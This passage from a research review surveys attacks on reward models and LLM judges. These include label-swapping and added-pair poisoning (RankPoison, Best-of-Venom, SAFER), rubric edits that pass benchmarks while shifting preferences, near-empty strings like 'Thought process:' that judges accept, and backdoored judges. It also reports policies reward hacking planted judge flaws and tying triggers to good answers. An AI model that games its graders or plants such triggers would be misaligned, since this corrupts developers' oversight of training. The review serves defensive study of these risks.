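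### Labels chosen for a purpose

Real errors are rarely spread evenly, and an attacker can concentrate errors much further. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an imperfect AI teacher with random flips, but also tests a real one, whose disagreements with people are concentrated on the style of the answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, presented RankPoison, an early method of this kind that changes only labels. It aimed to make a language model give longer answers, which cost more to generate, without making it noticeably less safe. They started with pairs from a safety dataset in which annotators had rejected the longer answer. They kept the pairs whose two answers received nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, so that swapping the labels would do little harm to safety. They then swapped the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.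 For comparison, they swapped labels on the same number of pairs, chosen at random from all those with a longer rejected answer, so the random swaps also favored longer answers.

| | Clean | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
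| Harmful answers from the policy | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made the policy's answers about a third longer, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point. The random version shows even more clearly what accuracy tests can miss, because it left that accuracy almost unchanged, yet the policy gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. Of the two poisoned reward models, the more accurate one produced the more harmful policy. Wang and colleagues mention this mismatch as an unresolved problem.

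They also tried a defence that discards the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. It only partly reversed the effect on length, and harmful answers rose to 12.0%. One reason may be that RankPoison selects pairs with nearly equal scores. When the margin is close to zero, the loss is about 0.69 whichever answer is labelled as better, so the loss doesn't distinguish these pairs. RankPoison does require access to the entire dataset, which an ordinary annotator would not have.

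In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added new pairs instead of swapping existing labels. They wanted a model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively. A language model wrote answers that resembled the preferred ones but included the desired mention. Some of the new pairs ranked these answers above rejected ones, and others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the opposite sentiment. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from Anthropic's dataset, and 3,500 to 349,000 from a collection of Reddit answers.

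Average accuracy on ordinary pairs was 71.8% before and after the attack on Anthropic's data, and went from 72.6% to 72.7% on the Reddit data. But the share of cases in which the reward model ranked the attacker's answer above the original preferred answer rose from 22% to 88% on Anthropic's data. On the Reddit data, the clean model already ranked the attacker's answer higher in 65% of cases, so the poison added only 25 percentage points, bringing the share to 90%.

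The accuracy test missed the attack because few ordinary test pairs would have mentioned that company or group. A developer would have to test for that particular bias to catch it, much as they would have to guess a secret trigger word.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a policy for three rounds on the reward model's top choices out of 32 answers. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of answers contained the desired mention, and 18 of 24 attacks met this criterion. Several of the positive attacks put the mention into at least 95% of answers, which users would surely notice. As in the experiments with secret trigger words, the attackers had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. When a clean reward model chose among the same answers, it picked few with the mention until most of the answers contained it. Using separate sources for preference data and fine-tuning data would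 therefore make the attack harder.

### Choosing examples by what the reward model has learned

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose which labels to swap by examining a reward model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as discriminatory content.

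The attack first identifies the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected answers in about 102,000 safety-related pairs. GPT-4o rates how closely each feature relates to safety, and 32 are kept. The pairs are then ranked by how much more strongly the safe features appear in the chosen answer, or the unsafe features in the rejected one. The attack swaps the labels of the top-ranked pairs because they give the clearest training signal about safety.

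The table gives results in per cent for a one-billion-parameter model. Before poisoning, the model scored 92.3 on RewardBench's safety questions and 89.4 on chat.

| How the attacker chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 0.5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Largest margin | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| Safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

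Swapping about 510 pairs chosen by feature lowered the model's safety score by 9 points, while swapping ten times as many at random had no visible effect on it. A three-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its safety score falling from 94.9 to 75.1 when 5% of the pairs were swapped by feature. The chat scores would not have revealed the attack, but RewardBench reports safety separately, and a developer who checked that score would be unlikely to miss a 20-point drop. This attack is therefore precise, but easier to detect than the one in *Best-of-Venom*.

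### Why a few chosen labels outweigh many random ones

Random swaps are spread across all the preferences in the data. Suppose 8,000 of the 102,000 pairs train the model to prefer refusing a dangerous request over answering it. Swapping 5,100 labels at random reverses about 400 of those pairs, and the remaining 7,600 easily outweigh them. If the attacker makes all 5,100 swaps within those 8,000 pairs, only 2,900 correct pairs are left, and most of the 8,000 now train the model to prefer answering.

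A false label also affects training more when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly than when the two scores are close. Each swapped label should therefore do more damage on an obvious pair, and the large-margin row in the table above supports this. A further test by Wang and colleagues also supports it. When they stopped restricting RankPoison to pairs with nearly equal scores, the reward model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.8% instead of 69.0%.

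Wu found the reverse. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu argues that this is because small-margin pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, but the gradient formula gives them only moderate weight. Annotators' labels on these pairs are also already close to random, so swapping them should change little. Accidentally mixing up the two conditions would produce this result, and an unusual way of ranking the pairs might too. Until someone repeats the test, the other two studies are better evidence.

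### Generative judges

Wu also studied language models as judges, but only prompted ones. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers and gave reasons for each choice. The experimenter then thanked the model for choosing the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer better. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement was far more effective, with models giving in at a median rate of 91.4% when the experimenter described their choice correctly but argued for the other answer.

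In a similar test on people, fifty annotators had to justify choices that Wu had secretly swapped, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. These findings suggest ways that wrong labels could enter a dataset unnoticed. They don't show how a judge would learn from such labels, because Wu did not train any judges on them.

A limited literature search found no experiment that trains generative judges on labels corrupted at a controlled rate, whether by supervised learning or by reinforcement learning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) hypothesizes that larger fine-tuned judges cope better with noisy training data because they reason better. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) comes closer to such an experiment. It flipped 10% of a judge's pairwise verdicts while using them to train an image generator, and the images got only slightly worse. However, those errors were in the judge's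 output, not in the data used to train the judge.

The training formulas suggest that, under supervised fine-tuning, a judge that writes only A or B responds to wrong labels much as a scalar model does. Randomly swapping labels should therefore reduce its confidence but leave most of its verdicts unchanged, so a developer who reads only the letter would see little difference.

The loss of confidence would matter more if the developer used the probabilities as a reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses a pointwise judge that scores from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If 20% of the judge's training labels were random scores, a well-fitted judge would on average give 8.1 to an answer that deserves a 9 and 0.9 to one that deserves a 0. The order of the answers would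 stay the same, but the range of rewards would shrink by a fifth.

Reinforcement learning should have a different effect. Suppose a judge earns 1 point when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't, and a share s of the labels is wrong. If the judge gives the correct verdict with probability q, its expected reward is

q·(1 − s) + (1 − q)·s = s + q·(1 − 2s).

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this grows with q, so the best strategy is to give the correct verdict every time. Noise slows the learning but does not make a fully trained judge less confident. If that is right, the developer of a scalar model or a supervised judge could notice the corruption from a shrinking margin, but the developer of a judge trained this way could not. Repeating Wu's swaps with all three kinds of model, and measuring both accuracy and confidence, would test the prediction.

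## Generative judges misled without any poisoned training data

A generative judge receives its grading instructions along with the answers each time it gives a verdict. Anyone who can change those instructions can therefore change its preferences without altering its training data or parameters. A scalar reward model normally receives only a prompt and an answer, so its preferences are fixed after training.

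Developers often change rubrics in ordinary work to remove ambiguities or add criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how they also use rubrics to produce training signals for other models. In BadJudge, the attacker had to put a trigger into the rubrics of the fine-tuning data beforehand, but someone who edits the rubric of a finished judge can skip that step.

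### Rubric edits that pass the benchmark

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what a dishonest rubric editor could achieve. In their scenario, a developer accepts a new rubric if the judge agrees with a benchmark's labels about as often as before. The developer then uses the judge on other data, the target domain, without checking its verdicts there. The attack succeeds if agreement on the target falls by more than a set margin while agreement on the benchmark stays within a small tolerance of its earlier level. Ding and colleagues call this rubric-induced preference drift.

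The judge was Qwen3-14B, with no further training. An automated search produced up to 30 rubrics per setting, discarded any that lowered benchmark accuracy on a validation set, and kept the one with the lowest target accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 new pairs from each domain.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark, before → after | Target, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, then real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 → 52.4 |
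| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, then creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 54.5 |
| Harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF, then RMB | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 → 54.7 |
| Harmlessness: Anthropic's data, then PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 → 62.7 |

The largest drop, given as "27.9%" in the paper's abstract, was 27.9 percentage points and took a fairly accurate judge close to chance. The other three drops were between 4.6 and 9.5 points.

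Rubrics written without any feedback on their performance also lowered accuracy, to 57.2% on the real-world questions (about half of the full effect) but only to 80.2% on RMB. These figures don't show how much drift honest editing causes, because Ding and colleagues picked the most harmful acceptable rubric for every method they compared.

Reading the edited rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem, since two language models and human reviewers preferred them to the originals in blind comparisons. In the published examples, the edits gave more weight to brevity or to avoiding a sensitive topic. When the assistant was asked whether it cheats at games, the judge with the original rubric chose an answer that said no and explained why cheating is unfair, which was also the labelled choice. With the edited rubric, it chose an answer that only said no.

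The same rubrics also misled two judges that were not used in the search, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. Target accuracy fell in all eight tests, by 2.1 to 21.7 points, so the problem is largely the rubrics' wording rather than a quirk of one model.

Ding and colleagues tried three defences. Giving the judge a few correctly graded examples hardly helped, and a majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark roughly halved the damage on both helpfulness targets but did not reduce it on RMB, where target accuracy still fell by 27.9 points even though accuracy on the second safety benchmark rose from 86.9% to 89.2%.

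A developer could look for drift without any labels by running the old and new rubrics on the same target answers and comparing the verdicts. If accuracy falls by 27.9 points, the judge must have changed its verdict on at least 27.9% of the pairs. Someone would still have to read a sample to decide which verdicts were better. The editor needed labels, and its search could use up to 2,000 labelled pairs from the target domain. A developer with the same data would have noticed the larger drops.

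### Policies trained on the drifted labels

To test whether the drift would spread to policies trained on the judge's labels, Ding and colleagues had the judge label 20,000 pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They used DPO to train policies on each set of labels. For harmlessness, they started from models without the usual safety training, so that existing refusals would not mask the effect. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies' answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the eight-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on the edited rubric's labels beat its counterpart, where 50 would mean no difference.

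| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| Target | Target | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7 | 23.9 |
| Both | Target | 43.0 | 34.1 |

The harmlessness policies did worst on benchmark prompts, even though the judge's benchmark accuracy had risen slightly under the edited rubric. Ding and colleagues explain that accuracy only measures agreement on a fixed set of pairs, while a policy learns from the whole pattern of the judge's preferences. As with swapped training labels, scattered errors largely cancel out, but errors that mostly favour the shorter answer teach the policy to be brief, even at the same accuracy.

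The policies became terse. One gave a one-word answer where a short explanation would have been more useful, and others refused harmless requests. But the win rates may exaggerate the harm, because language models used as evaluators often rate long answers higher than people do. Separate reward models gave similar results on the target prompts, but they can have the same bias. A comparison by human readers would be more convincing.

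Unlike a backdoor in a judge's weights, a bad rubric is easy to remove, since the developer only has to restore the old text. But restoring the text does not repair a policy already trained on labels the judge produced with the bad rubric.

### Near-empty answers accepted as correct

An attacker who can't change a judge's rubric may still control the response being judged. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and answer yes or no to whether the response matches the reference. The project began when a model in training started producing only phrases such as "Solution", and its judge kept rewarding them.

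The test used ten strings that contain no answer, including a single space, a colon and "Thought process:", as answers to problems from five datasets in mathematics and general reasoning, so every "yes" from a judge was a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over all strings and datasets, and the highest rate for any one combination of string and dataset, in per cent.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
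|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 1.1 | 11.5 |

GPT-4o's highest rate was on grade-school arithmetic, where it accepted a promise to solve the problem step by step as the solution. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

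The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, but they did not follow it. This differs from the drift in the rubric experiment, where the judges followed an instruction that was itself bad.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. A large judge may work out the answer itself, find that it matches the reference, and credit the response with it. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. But on one of the general datasets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes.

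Making the judge reason first was not a reliable defence either. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the largest Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on generative judges and likewise found that resistance depends heavily on the model and prompt template.

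### Why these strings are not backdoors

A string such as "Thought process:" resembles a trigger because it is short, unrelated to the question and able to produce the same wrong verdict on many problems, but nobody planted it. An attacker who poisons data chooses the trigger, and a clean copy of the model doesn't respond to it. Before the BadJudge poisoning, for example, answers containing "cf" almost never received the top score. The strings that Zhao and colleagues used work on unmodified models from several developers, and anyone can find them by trial and error.

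A defender who searches a judge for hidden triggers may find both planted triggers and strings that mislead judges even without poisoning. To show that someone planted a particular string, the defender would have to find that a comparable clean model ignores it.

Like poisoning, the repair adds examples to the training data, but these examples are correctly labelled. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled "no", and trained the same base model on the combined data. The new judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1%, with a maximum of 2.9%, although none of the ten test strings appeared in the added examples. Its agreement with human graders was almost unchanged.

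Most of the improvement, however, came from the ordinary training data. Fine-tuning on those 160,000 examples lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples then removed most of what was left. Qwen2.5-72B had labeled the ordinary data, so a judge can be far more resistant to these strings than the model that labeled its training data.

### Both kinds of model on the same altered answers

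Rubric edits can't affect a scalar reward model that reads no rubric, but an attacker can still exploit its preferences by changing the answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave the same altered answers to four scalar models and three general-purpose judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

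The scalar models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The generative judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar models chose it slightly less often than people did, but often on different pairs, so they still disagreed with the majority 40.6% of the time.

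Neither scalar reward models nor generative judges were more robust on every feature. The comparison is also weak evidence about the two designs, because the judges were large commercial models, while the scalar models had at most 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same dataset.

The scalar models may have learned their preferences from that dataset. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a given feature, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time for list formatting and 54.4% for jargon. Training teaches a model to give higher scores to a feature that predicts the preferred answer, whether the association is accidental or planted as a trigger. These figures show only a correlation, but an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports the explanation. They added pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature and trained the models further.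 Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 to 5 points for flattery and list formatting. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested robustness more broadly on seven scalar models and three generative judges. They altered RewardBench questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing the text or putting misleading comments in computer code. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for both kinds of model, in some cases to below 50%. In the original mathematics questions, correct and incorrect solutions always gave the final answer in different formats. Swapping those formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that models had partly learned to recognise the format.

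The generative judges in this test chose between the letters A and B without writing a critique. Such a judge works much like a scalar model, so similar losses are unsurprising. The test does not show whether a written critique would have helped.

Wu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the alterations then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points instead of 16.6. But accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, so accuracy on the altered ones rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%.

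## What changes when AI feedback replaces human preference labels

An attacker gains more by corrupting a judge when developers rely on it for more of the grading. Developers now train language models on preferences in three ways. In human labelling, people choose between answers and a scalar reward model learns from their choices, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. In AI labelling, a generative judge makes the choices and a scalar model learns from them. In direct AI reward, the judge grades the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, without a scalar model.

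AI labelling dates to at least 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model used written principles to pick the less harmful of two answers. Chen and colleagues count it among the early steps towards judging answers by explicit criteria rather than overall impressions of quality.

### What developers use now

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) named slowness as the obstacle to using generative judges widely in reinforcement learning, but NVIDIA was using one by the end of that year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge built from Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, selected public votes from Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA said it chose a generative judge because such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry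 models, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same base model and dataset for another policy, and its judge compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a newer judge compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4, and the reward is the average of its scores on separate rubrics. NVIDIA trained this judge to reason more briefly, which speeds up the policy's training.

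*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, also uses a pairwise judge with a fixed reference answer. A separate judge checks research reports against a rubric. StepFun trained the pairwise judge on preference pairs with a loss much like the scalar model's, so a wrong label should affect that judge similarly.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate reward model, trained on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek drops scalar reward models and has the policy itself grade answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this takes only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

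*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest recent case of AI labelling, though its developers used the labels directly in DPO, without a scalar reward model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of the preference pairs. For another 125,000, the developers used no judge and always labelled a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

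Developers of closed models publish less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, and the model's system card has a section on crowd workers. Both disclosures are compatible with any of the three routes.

Direct AI reward has become common among developers who publish their recipes, for tasks without a checkable answer. For coding and similar tasks, DeepSeek and StepFun use fixed rules or tests, which a corrupted judge can't influence. NVIDIA still uses human comparisons, but now to train the judge.

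### Who can corrupt what

Al Masoud and colleagues write a judge's verdict as R = P_θ(X, C), where θ is the model's parameters, X is the answers it evaluates, and C is the context, including any rubric. Poisoned training data or a poisoned base model changes θ, and a dishonest rubric editor changes C. The table shows how far each kind of corruption can reach.

| What the attacker corrupts | Human labelling | AI labelling | Direct AI reward |
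|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choices | The pairs that person labels | The judge, if those choices help train it | The judge, if those choices help train it |
| The judge's training data or base model | Not applicable | Every label that depends on the trigger | Every reward that depends on the trigger |
| The rubric | All annotators who follow it as a guideline | Every label made with it | Every reward given with it |

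Human and AI labelling also depend on the scalar reward model's base model, which an attacker could poison. But under AI labelling, the scalar model can also keep a judge's backdoor from reaching the policy, because the backdoor has to pass through the labels and the scalar model first and can be lost on the way. A backdoored judge affects the policy directly when it provides the reward itself.

The base model is the hardest part for a developer to check. NVIDIA can test a judge built on Qwen3, but it did not assemble the data Alibaba used to train the model. Nothing suggests that Qwen3 has a backdoor, but if it did, every judge built from it might inherit the backdoor.

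*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) says that earlier methods use labels from leading language models throughout the judge's training, while the reinforcement learning stage of its own method needs only widely available preference pairs. Those pairs train a judge and a rubric generator in turn, so a false label could distort both the criteria and the way the judge applies them.

Corrupting a single rubric usually affects fewer answers than corrupting a judge. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes and stores one rubric for each prompt, and the judge checks every answer to that prompt against it. One altered rubric affects all those answers but no other prompts, whereas a corrupted rubric generator could affect every prompt. GRPO also limits the damage, because a bad criterion can steer the policy only if answers to the same prompt score differently on it. The edits by Ding and colleagues created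 such differences by favouring short answers.

The models that write the answers also affect what the trained model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* finds that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled after DPO, although nobody had planted the habit. Training on only the pairs made without a judge raised the rate more than training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

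### One annotator and one judge on 100,000 pairs

A malicious annotator who labels 0.5% of a set of 100,000 preference pairs can corrupt 500 of them. If three people labelled each pair and the majority decided, that annotator could not overturn a preference the other two agreed on.

A judge labels all 100,000. Suppose it has a backdoor that always makes it prefer an answer with the trigger to one without. The backdoor then decides every pair in which only one answer has the trigger. If each answer has it with probability p, independently of the other, the share of such pairs is

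2p(1 − p).

When p = 2%, exactly one answer has the trigger in 3.92% of pairs. That is 3,920 pairs, nearly eight times as many as the annotator could corrupt. In another 40 pairs both answers have the trigger, so the backdoor gives neither an advantage.

If the trigger is equally common in good and bad answers, about half of the 3,920 verdicts would have been the same without the backdoor, so only about 1,960 labels are wrong. The other labels still help the attacker because they also train a scalar model to give higher scores to answers that contain the trigger.

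If no answer contains the trigger, the backdoor decides no pairs. If the trigger is a meaningless string that appears in one answer in a million, the backdoor would decide an expected 0.2 pairs out of 100,000. The judge's backdoor affects more pairs than the annotator does only when the trigger appears in more than about one answer in 400. An annotator who also writes the prompts, like the one in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, can avoid this problem by putting SUDO into every prompt they submit.

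Collecting more data also dilutes the annotator's attack but not the judge's. If the developer collects a million pairs and the annotator still labels 500, the corrupted share falls to 0.05%. With the judge, the share stays at 3.92% and the number of corrupted labels rises to 39,200. Errors by different annotators partly cancel out, but a backdoored judge makes the same error every time. If the developer reuses the judge to train another model, that model's labels will contain the same error. If the developer also used the judge to measure progress, the policy's scores would improve as it learned to write the trigger.

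With direct AI reward, the number of affected answers isn't fixed in advance. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 128 prompts per step with 16 answers each, or 2,048 answers per step. If 2% of those answers contained the trigger, the judge would reward about 41 triggered answers in the first step, and about 28% of prompts would have at least one. Training would then make the trigger more common, giving the judge more triggered answers to reward. A trigger found in one answer in a million would appear about once every 490 steps, too rarely to start this process.

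### Answers that are better and biased

The arithmetic takes the trigger's frequency as given, but the policy can influence its own training data by tying a trigger to good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write both good answers that mentioned the word "AI" and poor answers that did not. In the main experiment, the model showed this pattern mostly when the prompt contained "can you", a phrase that occurs naturally in many requests.

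GPT-4.1 labelled the training data by ranking four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and a scalar reward model was trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. The scalar model learned to reward the word along with quality, and in new pairs with similar content it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

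PPO training then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. In a variant without a trigger phrase, the policy mentioned "AI" regardless of the prompt, and the reward model picked the best of up to 16 answers. The table compares the result with the highest share any reward model could reach if every answer were equally likely to contain the word. The last row repeats the calculation for a rare trigger. All figures are percentages.

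| Answers to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers with "AI" (measured) | 45.4 | 65.0 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Highest possible share (calculated) | 45.4 | 70.2 | 91.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Highest possible share for a trigger in 0.1% of answers (calculated) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The rise to 97.2% was possible because nearly half the answers already contained the word, and a reward model can only select for a trigger that appears in the policy's outputs.

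Human labels would not have prevented this. When people labelled the pairs, "AI" appeared only in the preferred answer in 36.1% of cases and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%. Replacing the reward model did not help either. Four independent reward models gave lower scores to answers containing the word when content was similar, but they still selected more answers with "AI" as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better.

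To isolate the effect of the biased labels, Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for two policies that had no link between quality and the word "AI". PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, and they better indicate what corrupted labels can do to an ordinary policy. In another test, which mixed biased pairs into ordinary human-labelled data, amplification appeared when the biased pairs made up 5% of the total. Rando and Tramèr also needed 5% for a backdoor to survive PPO, but the match is probably a coincidence, since Hahm and colleagues' test selected among finished answers instead of using PPO.

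Two standard remedies, reward models designed to resist misleading features, kept the share of answers with "AI" to 59% and 67% under PPO, but the policies also improved less. The experimenters had to create the link between quality and bias deliberately, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training.

### Which flaws a policy finds in a judge

Two other experiments used direct AI reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a generative judge that graded answers against rubrics. They did not poison its training data. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gave the normal score, a second copy checked whether the answer had a certain feature, and the reward was

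score + 0.5·b,

where b was 1 if the feature was present and 0 otherwise. This is close to an ideal backdoor, a fixed bonus for a trigger. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. The table shows the training step at which it began to exploit the bonus.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
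| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that the policy missed two of the eight flaws because it rarely produced those features on those tasks. For the other six, they measured how often each feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, the policy exploited a flaw sooner when its feature went together with good answers. The same link drove Hahm and colleagues' results.

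The exploitation hurt the policy's performance on health questions. Ordinary training raised its test score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of rarity more directly. They used seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference. The flaws were natural ones, mostly near-empty answers and false claims of correctness, including the "Thought process:" string that Zhao and colleagues had studied. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure before training:

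exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards it produces per step. If the policy never writes the pattern, its exposure is zero, even if the judge always accepts it.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never wrote these patterns on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 answers, and in three control runs the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. So the experimenters added the patterns to its fine-tuning data, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The policy then exploited a flaw in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, even though in six of them that was not the pattern the judge accepted most often.

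The 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues also ran a milder test with only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the two patterns so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the correct winner in all six runs.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. At 256 answers per step, a perfect backdoor, with its acceptance rate of 100%, would reach that exposure if the policy wrote the trigger in about 0.75% of its answers. Exploited patterns had been rewarded at least 234 times before they took hold, which would take about 900,000 steps if one answer in a million contained the trigger. Longer training or larger batches would lower the required frequency. All these figures come from one small policy.

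The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it more weight. A backdoored judge may therefore do the most harm on prompts that the policy rarely answers well.

Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often, provided the policy still occasionally wrote the second pattern. A backdoor with a very high acceptance rate could replace a natural flaw in the same way.

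None of these experiments trained a judge on poisoned data, but they all indicate that an attacker who plants a rare trigger in a judge must also get the policy to write it. One way is to poison the policy's fine-tuning data, as Sanderson and colleagues did to help their backdoor survive PPO. In DeepSeek-V4, where one model is both judge and policy, a single poisoned dataset could conceivably teach the model both to reward the trigger and to write it. However, learning one is not the same as learning the other, and no published test seems to have tried this. The attacker could instead make the judge reward something common, such as a friendly tone. The policy would find that quickly, but people would also be more likely to notice the result.

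### The case for AI labels

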